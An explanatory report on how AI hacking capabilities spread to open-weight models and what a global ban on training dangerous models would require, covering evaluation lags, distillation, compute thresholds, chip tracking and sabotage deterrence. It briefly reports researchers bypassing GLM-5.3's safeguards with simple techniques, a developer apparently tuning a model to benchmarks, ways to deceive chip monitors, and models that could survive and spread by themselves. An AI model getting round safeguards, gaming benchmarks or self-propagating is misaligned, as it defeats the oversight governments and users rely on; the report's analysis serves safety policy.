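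One likely reason is that the filter applied only to the further training, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept whatever its predecessor had already learned. Another is that hacking skills are harder to separate from useful ones than dangerous biology knowledge is. A model can write good software without knowing which mutations make a virus spread, but understanding how code fails helps it both write software and exploit it. Automated AI research would pose the same difficulty because it draws on programming and mathematics that customers want for other purposes.

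AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrower goal than making the model harmless. According to Maier, Moonshot places Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed models that customers had already been using for three months or more. The company adds that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Moonshot also reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so attackers who wanted an open model already had a slightly better option.

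This policy limits who goes first but not how capable an open model may become, because the level Moonshot considers acceptable rises whenever closed developers advance. The comparison with closed models also leaves out their safeguards. A closed model that scores 95 per cent but blocks most attack requests may give a criminal less help than an open one that scores 81 per cent and blocks nothing. A stricter policy would compare an open model with the help a criminal can get from closed models with their safeguards in place.

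### What can still be undone

Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose control of AI by how easily they could recover. He considers it almost impossible to reverse either the training of a catastrophically dangerous model or its release, but he considers a state's refusal to admit inspectors reversible because a government can change its mind.

For a government trying to keep a model away from criminals, training and release are very different. After training, officials know which company has the weights and can order it to guard or delete them. If the company obeys an order to delete them and nobody has stolen a copy, the model is gone. Sharing the weights with a few partners makes recall less reliable, and publishing them makes it impossible. If rival states need proof of deletion, however, it makes sense to treat training and release alike, because nobody can prove deletion in either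 case.

Companies can withdraw access to a model that runs on their own servers, as long as they keep the weights private. They can also reverse a decision to filter a model, but only by making it more dangerous. Moonshot could publish the unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro at any time if it kept a copy. If it decided that 81 per cent was too high, it could release a weaker model, but people who had downloaded the current one would have no reason to switch.

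## How soon does a contained capability reappear elsewhere?

Guarding or deleting a model's weights delays the spread of a capability only until another developer builds a model that can do the same. A rival with enough chips can train one from scratch. A developer with fewer chips can train its model on the answers of a leading model (distillation) or use methods that other researchers have published. Developers who can do none of these can wait, because training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year.

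The delay depends on who is catching up. Leading companies can reach similar capabilities at almost the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Developers of open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed models at hacking. A group with only a few chips might have to wait years.

### Two companies find weaknesses in cryptography

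In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there, but both companies made their discoveries "in recent months", most likely because both had just built models that were good enough at mathematics. If so, hiding one company's result would not have prevented the other's discovery.

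In their joint statement, the companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and exact dates. They also didn't say whether they had found the same weakness, so outsiders can't work out whether one company repeated the other's discovery or how long that took. Both are American companies with huge numbers of chips, so the case is weak evidence about less well-equipped developers. There would have been no joint statement if only one had found something, so this single example can't show how often leading companies make the same discovery.

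The companies seem to expect others to catch up. They wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they moved their own switch to newer cryptography up from several years away to the first half of 2027. They have restricted access to the findings, but these may be harder to guard than a model, because a mathematician might be able to explain a weakness in one conversation. The announcement also helps rivals a little, because they now know there is something to find.

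### Measuring the lag

The evidence on open-weight models is better, because anyone can test them. Let C(t) be the best closed model's score at time t, and O(t) the best open model's score. The lag is the length of time L for which

O(t) = C(t − L)

Testers look for an older closed model that did about as well as a new open one and count the months between their releases.

In July 2026, AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding software flaws and attacking websites. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

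The open models did less well on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. On the 32-step attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it came out. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months therefore describes the strongest open model, and weaker ones can be further behind. For most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months.

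The estimate is rougher for difficult work. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so solving one more of them would raise a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points. Another 43 tasks suited people with at most about three years of cybersecurity experience. AISI found the four-month lag at all four levels of difficulty, and the closed models closest to the open ones stayed the same when AISI used 96 tasks and let each model read and write 20 times as much text. But AISI tested only a few networks, and when a model got stuck, it couldn't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

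A lag measured when an open model comes out is also the shortest it will be for a while. GLM-5.2 caught up with Opus 4.6 after four months, but open models would match capabilities slightly beyond Opus 4.6 only with the next strong release. AISI counts from release dates, so its measurements leave out the time a closed model spends inside the company before release.

Once an open model has caught up, it can be much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was far larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28, so the same budget would pay for about 45 times as many attacks with DeepSeek. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and someone running a model on their own machines would have different costs.

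### Kimi K3's gap and its lag

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covers two tests. In one, ExploitBench, a model has to turn each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into a working attack, and it earns credit for the stages along the way.

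In a test on 41 flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, so its whole score came from partial progress. The American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, reached that stage on an average of 20 flaws.

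The other test was the 32-step network attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Without that success, its average would have been about step 15.

The gap in scores between open and closed models is roughly the time lag between them multiplied by the speed at which closed models are improving, so it can widen while the lag stays the same. An open model five months behind will score 10 points lower if closed models gain 2 points a month, and 40 points lower if they gain 8. Closed models had improved sharply in April, so the gap would have widened even if open models had stayed the same number of months behind.

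Older results on the same network attack give a better estimate of Kimi K3's lag. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports AISI's earlier averages of 16 steps for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview, which at that point finished the attack in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3 was therefore slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, released in February, and clearly behind Mythos Preview, released in April, which puts its lag on this test at roughly three to five months. The estimate is approximate because each model made only ten attempts. It also doesn't cover building exploits, where Kimi K3 completed no attacks, which suggests a longer lag.

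### What a follower can learn from a leader's answers

Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's model Fable, a practice known as distillation. He also alleged that the company had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by American export controls.

The Decoder argues that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a company that collected answers from Anthropic's models to train its own would get plenty of material on programming but very little on building exploits.

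This is plausible, but the scores can't prove it. Kimi K3 would have had the same weakness if Moonshot had trained it without any outside model and paid little attention to exploits. Moonshot's later results also suggest that a developer can build a model that is good at hacking without the answers that a leading developer blocks. The company traced Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement to security material and practice exercises, although some of it could have come from other companies' models.

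If The Decoder is right, a classifier that blocks a dangerous answer also keeps that answer out of a follower's training data. This benefit is limited, because the follower can still use the answers that get through to teach its model general programming, then train it on hacking separately.

### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview?

AISI warned in July that its results couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the large improvements that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 within weeks, providing a partial answer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete exploits without human help. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) gives the count as 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, a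 difference that could easily be due to chance.

An open-weight model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits about five months after Anthropic announced it, a lag within AISI's range. Distillation from Mythos Preview itself probably doesn't explain the match, because Anthropic had given access only to selected partners.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open models, but Z.ai, which has the opposite interest, also advertised GLM-5.3's hacking ability. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports an ExploitBench score of 54.4 per cent. If that figure is comparable with the government tests, GLM-5.3 was about halfway between Kimi K3 and the leading American models of July. CAISI, which has no model to sell, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

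The evidence is weaker on attacks with many stages. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 such attacks at least once, a generous standard, in tests by the security company Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, so GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits but not its reliability over a whole attack.

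Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, but it doesn't settle the matter. Moonshot measured its 81 per cent success rate on a different set of flaws, so the score can't be compared with Mythos Preview's scores.

GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to restrict its abilities. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Even so, the harm may come later than the capability, or be smaller than people fear. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker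 used.

### The lag outside hacking

AISI's figure of a four to seven month lag applies only to hacking, and open models may be closer to the frontier on other work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Moonshot reports on its Kimi site that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent. That is ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 58.2 per cent, and just behind Claude Opus 5.5, at 66.4 per cent, so the lag on this one test is close to zero.

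However, benchmark scores can overstate an open model's abilities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned the earlier Kimi K3 to do well on common benchmarks at the expense of other tasks. He too is judging a competitor, but his broader point fits AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was further behind on long network attacks than on short tasks.

There are demonstrations of automated AI research, but no comparable estimate of the lag. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 wrote a compiler, which translates code into GPU instructions, and that the compiler matched or beat established tools on the tests it supported. In another demonstration, the model designed a small chip in a single 48-hour run without human help. Clark notes that Moonshot didn't describe using any of this work to train Kimi K3 itself. Writing a good compiler is part of AI research,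 but a model that can do it may still be unable to decide which experiments are worth running.

### Closed models have moved on

When GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits, closed models were already moving past that level. In November, two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated networks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to break into it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the Zero Energy test network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest of these took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that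 the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

A setup error made the test somewhat easier than AISI intended, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a large improvement. The average success rate on Irregular's attack scenarios rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate set of challenges on real software and hardware, neither model solved any in the hardest category.

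In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Seven months later, OpenAI's models could reliably break into a well-secured one. So an open model that is seven months behind can be much less capable, and the same lag matters more when closed models improve faster.

The improvement also means that a government might lose control of the ability to attack weakly defended networks while it could still contain the ability to break into well-defended ones. AISI ran its test in November, so if the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will be able to break into Zero Energy between about March and June 2027. It could take longer if the newest abilities depend on computing power that open developers don't have, or less time if one of those developers is already close.

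### How fast training gets cheaper

Open-weight developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai still need many chips. Over time, smaller groups may be able to train dangerous models too, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

If a training run takes N chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a run of the same length takes

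N ÷ r^t

chips of the same type. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, after four years it is 100,000 ÷ 81, or about 1,200 chips. If it falls by a factor of 10, only 10 chips are needed.

| Yearly fall in computation | Chips after one year | After two years | After four years | Time until 10 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
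| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 | 1,200 | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 4 years |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 | Less than one | 2.2 years |

Running Kimi K3 takes about ten chips. If training a dangerous model came to need only that many, inspectors could no longer find developers by looking for huge data centres. A cluster of 1,200 chips is much easier to find than ten, though it could fit in an ordinary-looking building.

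The rate at which compute requirements fall is not well known, and it makes a large difference. If requirements fall threefold each year, a government that sets a compute threshold has more than eight years before ten chips are enough. At the highest estimate, it has little more than two years. These estimates describe past progress, which could slow once researchers have found the easier savings. But the table leaves out improvements in the chips themselves, which would further reduce the number needed.

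A follower benefits from a better method only if it learns about it, and publication makes that easy. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, and any developer could then use it without repeating their work. Leading companies now keep many methods secret, so a small group's costs may fall more slowly than a leader's. But open-weight developers often publish technical papers along with their models, which passes some of the savings on to everyone else.

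### Leaders gain from efficiency too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) argues that cheaper training lets more developers reach any given level of ability, but also lets every developer get a better model from the chips it already has. The companies with the most chips are therefore likely to reach new capabilities first and may stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

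Suppose one company has 100,000 chips, another has 1,000, and better methods make every chip ten times as productive. The smaller company can now train a model that would have taken 10,000 chips before, and the larger can train one that would have taken a million. The larger company still has a hundred times as much effective computing power.

Whether this lead protects anyone depends on the capability. It might protect against hacking, because a company with a better model can find and fix software flaws before attackers find them with a weaker one. It would help much less against a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Such a model would be just as dangerous even if better ones existed, unless the better ones helped people detect or treat the disease.

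The argument also assumes that the leaders keep training larger models. If a ban held them below a fixed threshold, they could no longer use better methods to stay far ahead, while a violator with 1,000 hidden chips would get closer to the forbidden level every year. Barnett therefore expects that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would also have to restrict some of the research that makes training more efficient.

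## What would a global ban on training dangerous models require?

To stop a dangerous capability from reappearing, governments would have to prevent anyone from training a model that has it, and keep doing so as training gets cheaper. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan, a draft treaty of fifteen articles. Its four authors, including Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

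Scher and his co-authors mainly want to prevent superintelligence, which they fear could cause human extinction. They would do this by halting general progress in AI, which would also stop developers from training models that are better at hacking or at helping with biological weapons.

### The draft agreement

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

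Many existing models already exceed the main limit of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit training computation instead and set the limit low to leave a margin for error. That margin shrinks every year because they assume that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds annually. A training run at the limit in late 2026 could therefore match one that used 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier.

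The draft would let people keep using existing models, because in 2025 its authors didn't think that running them would do much to speed up the development of superintelligence. That includes models that can already hack, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are public. For hacking, the draft could only stop developers from training models that are much better at it.

Under the draft, anyone with a linked cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared data centre that inspectors could visit. Owners would keep their chips, and those whose small clusters had to move could use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement.

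The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which could add other members later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The council's decisions would need the consent of every member, which weakens the draft's inspections. A member state could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve the inspection first, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. Scher points out in his later paper on research limits that a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has no right to refuse such an inspection, although no state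 has yet used the procedure. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would keep gathering their own intelligence, but an inspection that the main rival can refuse still provides much less assurance.

### Why the plan targets chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Two or three companies supply most of the fast memory used with the processors. China is building its own supply chain, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

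Most of the chips are also concentrated in a few countries and companies. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025.

Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

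Small clusters are also slow. Under favourable assumptions an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, so N chips complete a run of C FLOP in

C ÷ (N × 10^15) seconds.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have registered clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
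| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

On this timetable, authorities would find most clusters at about the time those clusters could finish a banned training run. The timetable leaves little room for delay, and it is more realistic than the treaty text, which gives states only 120 days to find and declare every cluster above 16 chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish banned training from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most methods for verifying AI agreements needed years of development, but inspectors with enough access could often make up for missing technology.

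| Method | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | People count the chips and make sure that none leave | Ready now, if states grant access |
| Location checks | A chip replies to servers in known places, and the delays show roughly where it is | Two to five years away, on a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues still used in 2025 |
| Slow connections | Limits on data flow keep groups of chips from training together | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
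| Repeating declared work | Inspectors rerun part of a logged job and compare the results | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Guard processors | A tamper-resistant processor beside each chip records or limits its work | Under two years to design and test one version, on a 2024 estimate |

Slowing the connections between groups of chips is among the more promising methods. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates to its weights, while a model answering a question sends out only a little text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The group could then run models for customers but would be of little use in a large training run.

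Location checks depend on a secret key inside each chip. Someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and current chips are probably not secure enough to stop a determined government from doing so.

If no method gives enough assurance, the draft would require owners to switch their chips off while inspectors watch. A shutdown would be easy to verify, but the owners would lose everything the chips could have earned. Military data centres would be harder to inspect, because a government may refuse to let a rival's inspectors in even if it has nothing to hide.

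### Limiting research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. The restrictions would cover work on better AI chips and on training spread across many sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

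Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance. Whistle-blower schemes, interviews and ordinary intelligence gathering would be the easiest to start. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistle-blowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Software could also scan the code of companies with the relevant expertise for banned research, and people would look only at what it flagged.

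Inspectors could also catch violators when they try to use what they have learned. A secret team might invent a better training method on eight chips but would probably need a much larger cluster to make full use of it. If inspectors review the code for every large run, they can look for methods that are not on the approved list. This works only if the team has no large hidden cluster.

Making the research illegal would deter most people even without perfect monitoring. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Progress might fall by less than effort if the most productive researchers carried on, for example by moving to a country that refused to cooperate or working in a government's classified laboratory.

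### Smuggled chips

American export controls give some idea of how well governments can track chips today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is equal to about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up known allegations of missing or diverted chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false claims and unnoticed smuggling to get about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the amount each one sold, which gave about 700,000. Both results are rough. Epoch AI assumed that outsiders had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the smuggling, and its evidence could not narrow that range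 much.

CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, estimated the number for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's 169,000. Epoch AI based part of its model on CNAS's, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the illegal sale of 130 servers containing advanced Nvidia chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors called an Nvidia manager the "central figure". Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that American authorities have arrested the owner of a California technology company, who is accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers. Trade records suggest further smuggling through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from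 Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

A government may be able to find chips that were smuggled into its country. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and many may sit in ordinary data centres that Chinese officials could find if China joined a ban. Convincing the United States that they had found them all would be harder, because smuggling leaves few reliable sales records to check against.

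### How much cheating could a ban tolerate?

A country can't train a frontier model with a handful of hidden chips, so a ban can tolerate some holdouts as long as nobody has yet trained the dangerous model and no holdout has enough chips to train it. Polio eradication has less room for holdouts, because a country with a handful of cases can reinfect its neighbours.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and that a violator is willing to train for a year, or about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. If the computation required falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years the violator needs

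10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 × r^t)

Training a dangerous model would take about 3,200 H100 chips now. If the number needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will be about 350 after two years and 39 after four. After nearly five years, 16 chips would be enough, and nobody would have to declare a cluster that small. If the number falls by a factor of 10 each year, it will reach 16 in a little over two years.

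Limits on research matter so much because they reduce r. If they brought r down to 1.3, it would take about 20 years for 16 chips to become enough to train the model. Starting the ban earlier, when the model still takes ten times as much computation to train, would add only about two years if r stayed at 3.

In this example, a violator needs only 0.5% of the chips that smugglers may have taken into China. The number needed is fixed, so it will not rise as the world's stock grows and the chips smuggled so far become a smaller share of it. New computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI.

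Violators could also combine clusters that are each too small to declare. In the example, 200 groups of 16 chips would be enough if they could train together over the internet. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to detect it. Training over slow connections is still harder than training in one building, though leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to make it more efficient. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of undeclared clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or lowering the 16-chip limit, though a lower limit would mean tracking many more small owners.

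This slack disappears once somebody has trained the model and its weights have leaked. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would have to declare, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a compressed copy of Kimi K3.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose control of AI. His ratings of how hard each would be to reverse are judgements rather than measurements.

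| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued efficiency gains; new approaches that need far less training; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can survive and spread by itself |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; better training across small clusters; failed research limits; dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
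| Reversible | Ways to deceive chip monitors; lobbying by AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

The five developments he considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or model weights, which people can copy. Chips wear out and governments can seize them, so he thinks regaining control of them is difficult but possible.

A reversible failure can still do permanent damage. If a government refuses inspections for two years and then relents, inspectors can return, but researchers may have found better training methods or trained a dangerous model in the meantime. In Barnett's analysis, refusing inspections can cause research limits to fail, which can cause further efficiency gains.

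He also warns that governments may not notice when it has become too late for a ban. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends measures that keep a ban possible without imposing one yet. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and restrict exports of chip-making equipment. These measures cost much less than a ban, but rivals may see the export restrictions as an attempt to hold them back.

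### Sanctions and sabotage

Under the draft, enforcement begins with sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and appeals to the United Nations Security Council. If these fail or would take too long, a member could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. It could also do this to non-members. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the executive council would review the attack afterwards. Because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

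A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing this would be hard. Sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rival states could restrain each other without a treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction. In their account, if one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, beginning with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter any state from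 trying. They argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position, because a large AI project is easy to damage.

Critics doubt that a rival would know when to attack. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and an important advance may look from outside like ordinary work in a data centre. Supporters reply that large projects employ many people and that spies can infiltrate companies. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line, as long as a state approaching it has reason to expect an attack. These replies are fairly convincing for a project with thousands of staff, but less so if AI systems do most of the research, because fewer people would know about it and rivals would have less time to react.

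Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet cyberattack, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, yet both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. An AI developer could restore its model from a backup and move to another data centre. Supporters answer that a rival can attack again, and that repeated delays may make the project pointless or bring the two sides to negotiate.

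The most serious objection is that an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on how attacks might escalate and by building data centres away from cities. But a state that expects an attack has reason to bury its data centres or scatter its chips. That would make inspections harder to arrange and give its rivals more reason to use cyberattacks and secret agents.

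A treaty would make the threat of sabotage more useful in one way, because inspectors would know where the large clusters were. But neither airstrikes nor sanctions can stop a group with 16 chips if nobody knows where it is. As training gets cheaper, enforcement therefore depends less on force and more on finding the people doing it.

### Would the ban concentrate power or cost too much?

The draft would give the United States and China unusual authority over everyone else. They alone would sit on the executive council at first, and they could amend the treaty without other members' consent. Governments would also track researchers and monitor private data centres. Scher warns that officials could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

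Scher and colleagues accept that the ban creates some risk of authoritarianism but think the present course creates more. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold power that nobody could challenge. To limit abuse of the ban, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control by several states. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, or that several competing companies will reach it together, has less reason to accept intrusive monitoring now.

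Under the ban, people would also go without whatever benefits better general-purpose models would have brought, possibly for decades. The authors reply that people could keep using existing models and that developers could still build specialised ones. They would consider lifting the ban once researchers had a long record of solving safety problems and governments had ways to prevent misuse. They accept that the delay would be a serious loss, but consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction too great a risk to take for faster progress.

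A government that shares this estimate may think a halt is worth the sacrifice. One that worries mainly about hacking could improve network security instead and let AI development continue, so it would see a much weaker case for a halt. It might sign only in return for something else it wanted, or not sign at all.

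## What do the states and companies that could hold out want?

The United States and China each want to keep dangerous AI capabilities from criminals, but neither has offered to give those capabilities up. Officials talk about danger when discussing either policy, so a ban on exporting hacking tools can look like a step towards global containment even if the government imposing it keeps building such tools at home. Some companies would lose business if everyone kept model weights private, and many smaller countries want models that no foreign government can take away.

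### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Technology Export Catalogue* that the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and keep altering it, making it harder for antivirus software to recognise. Companies would need a licence to export technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can help with both tasks, so the draft's reach depends largely on whether officials apply it to any model with these abilities or only to tools built for the purpose.

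The state-run newspaper Global Times, in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), describes further bans, which cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data and of AI agents that serve the armed forces, critical networks or central government work.

The ministry says it fears that "non-state actors" could obtain such technology and endanger both China and the rest of the world. That is an argument for nonproliferation. The draft deals only with exports, so it would leave Chinese companies and agencies free to develop and use a malicious-code generator.

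The treatment of ordinary models depends on how they leave the country, as Xie and Huang explain.

| How a restricted model or technology reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Customers use the model online, through an app or as a small version on their own device | Outside the controls |
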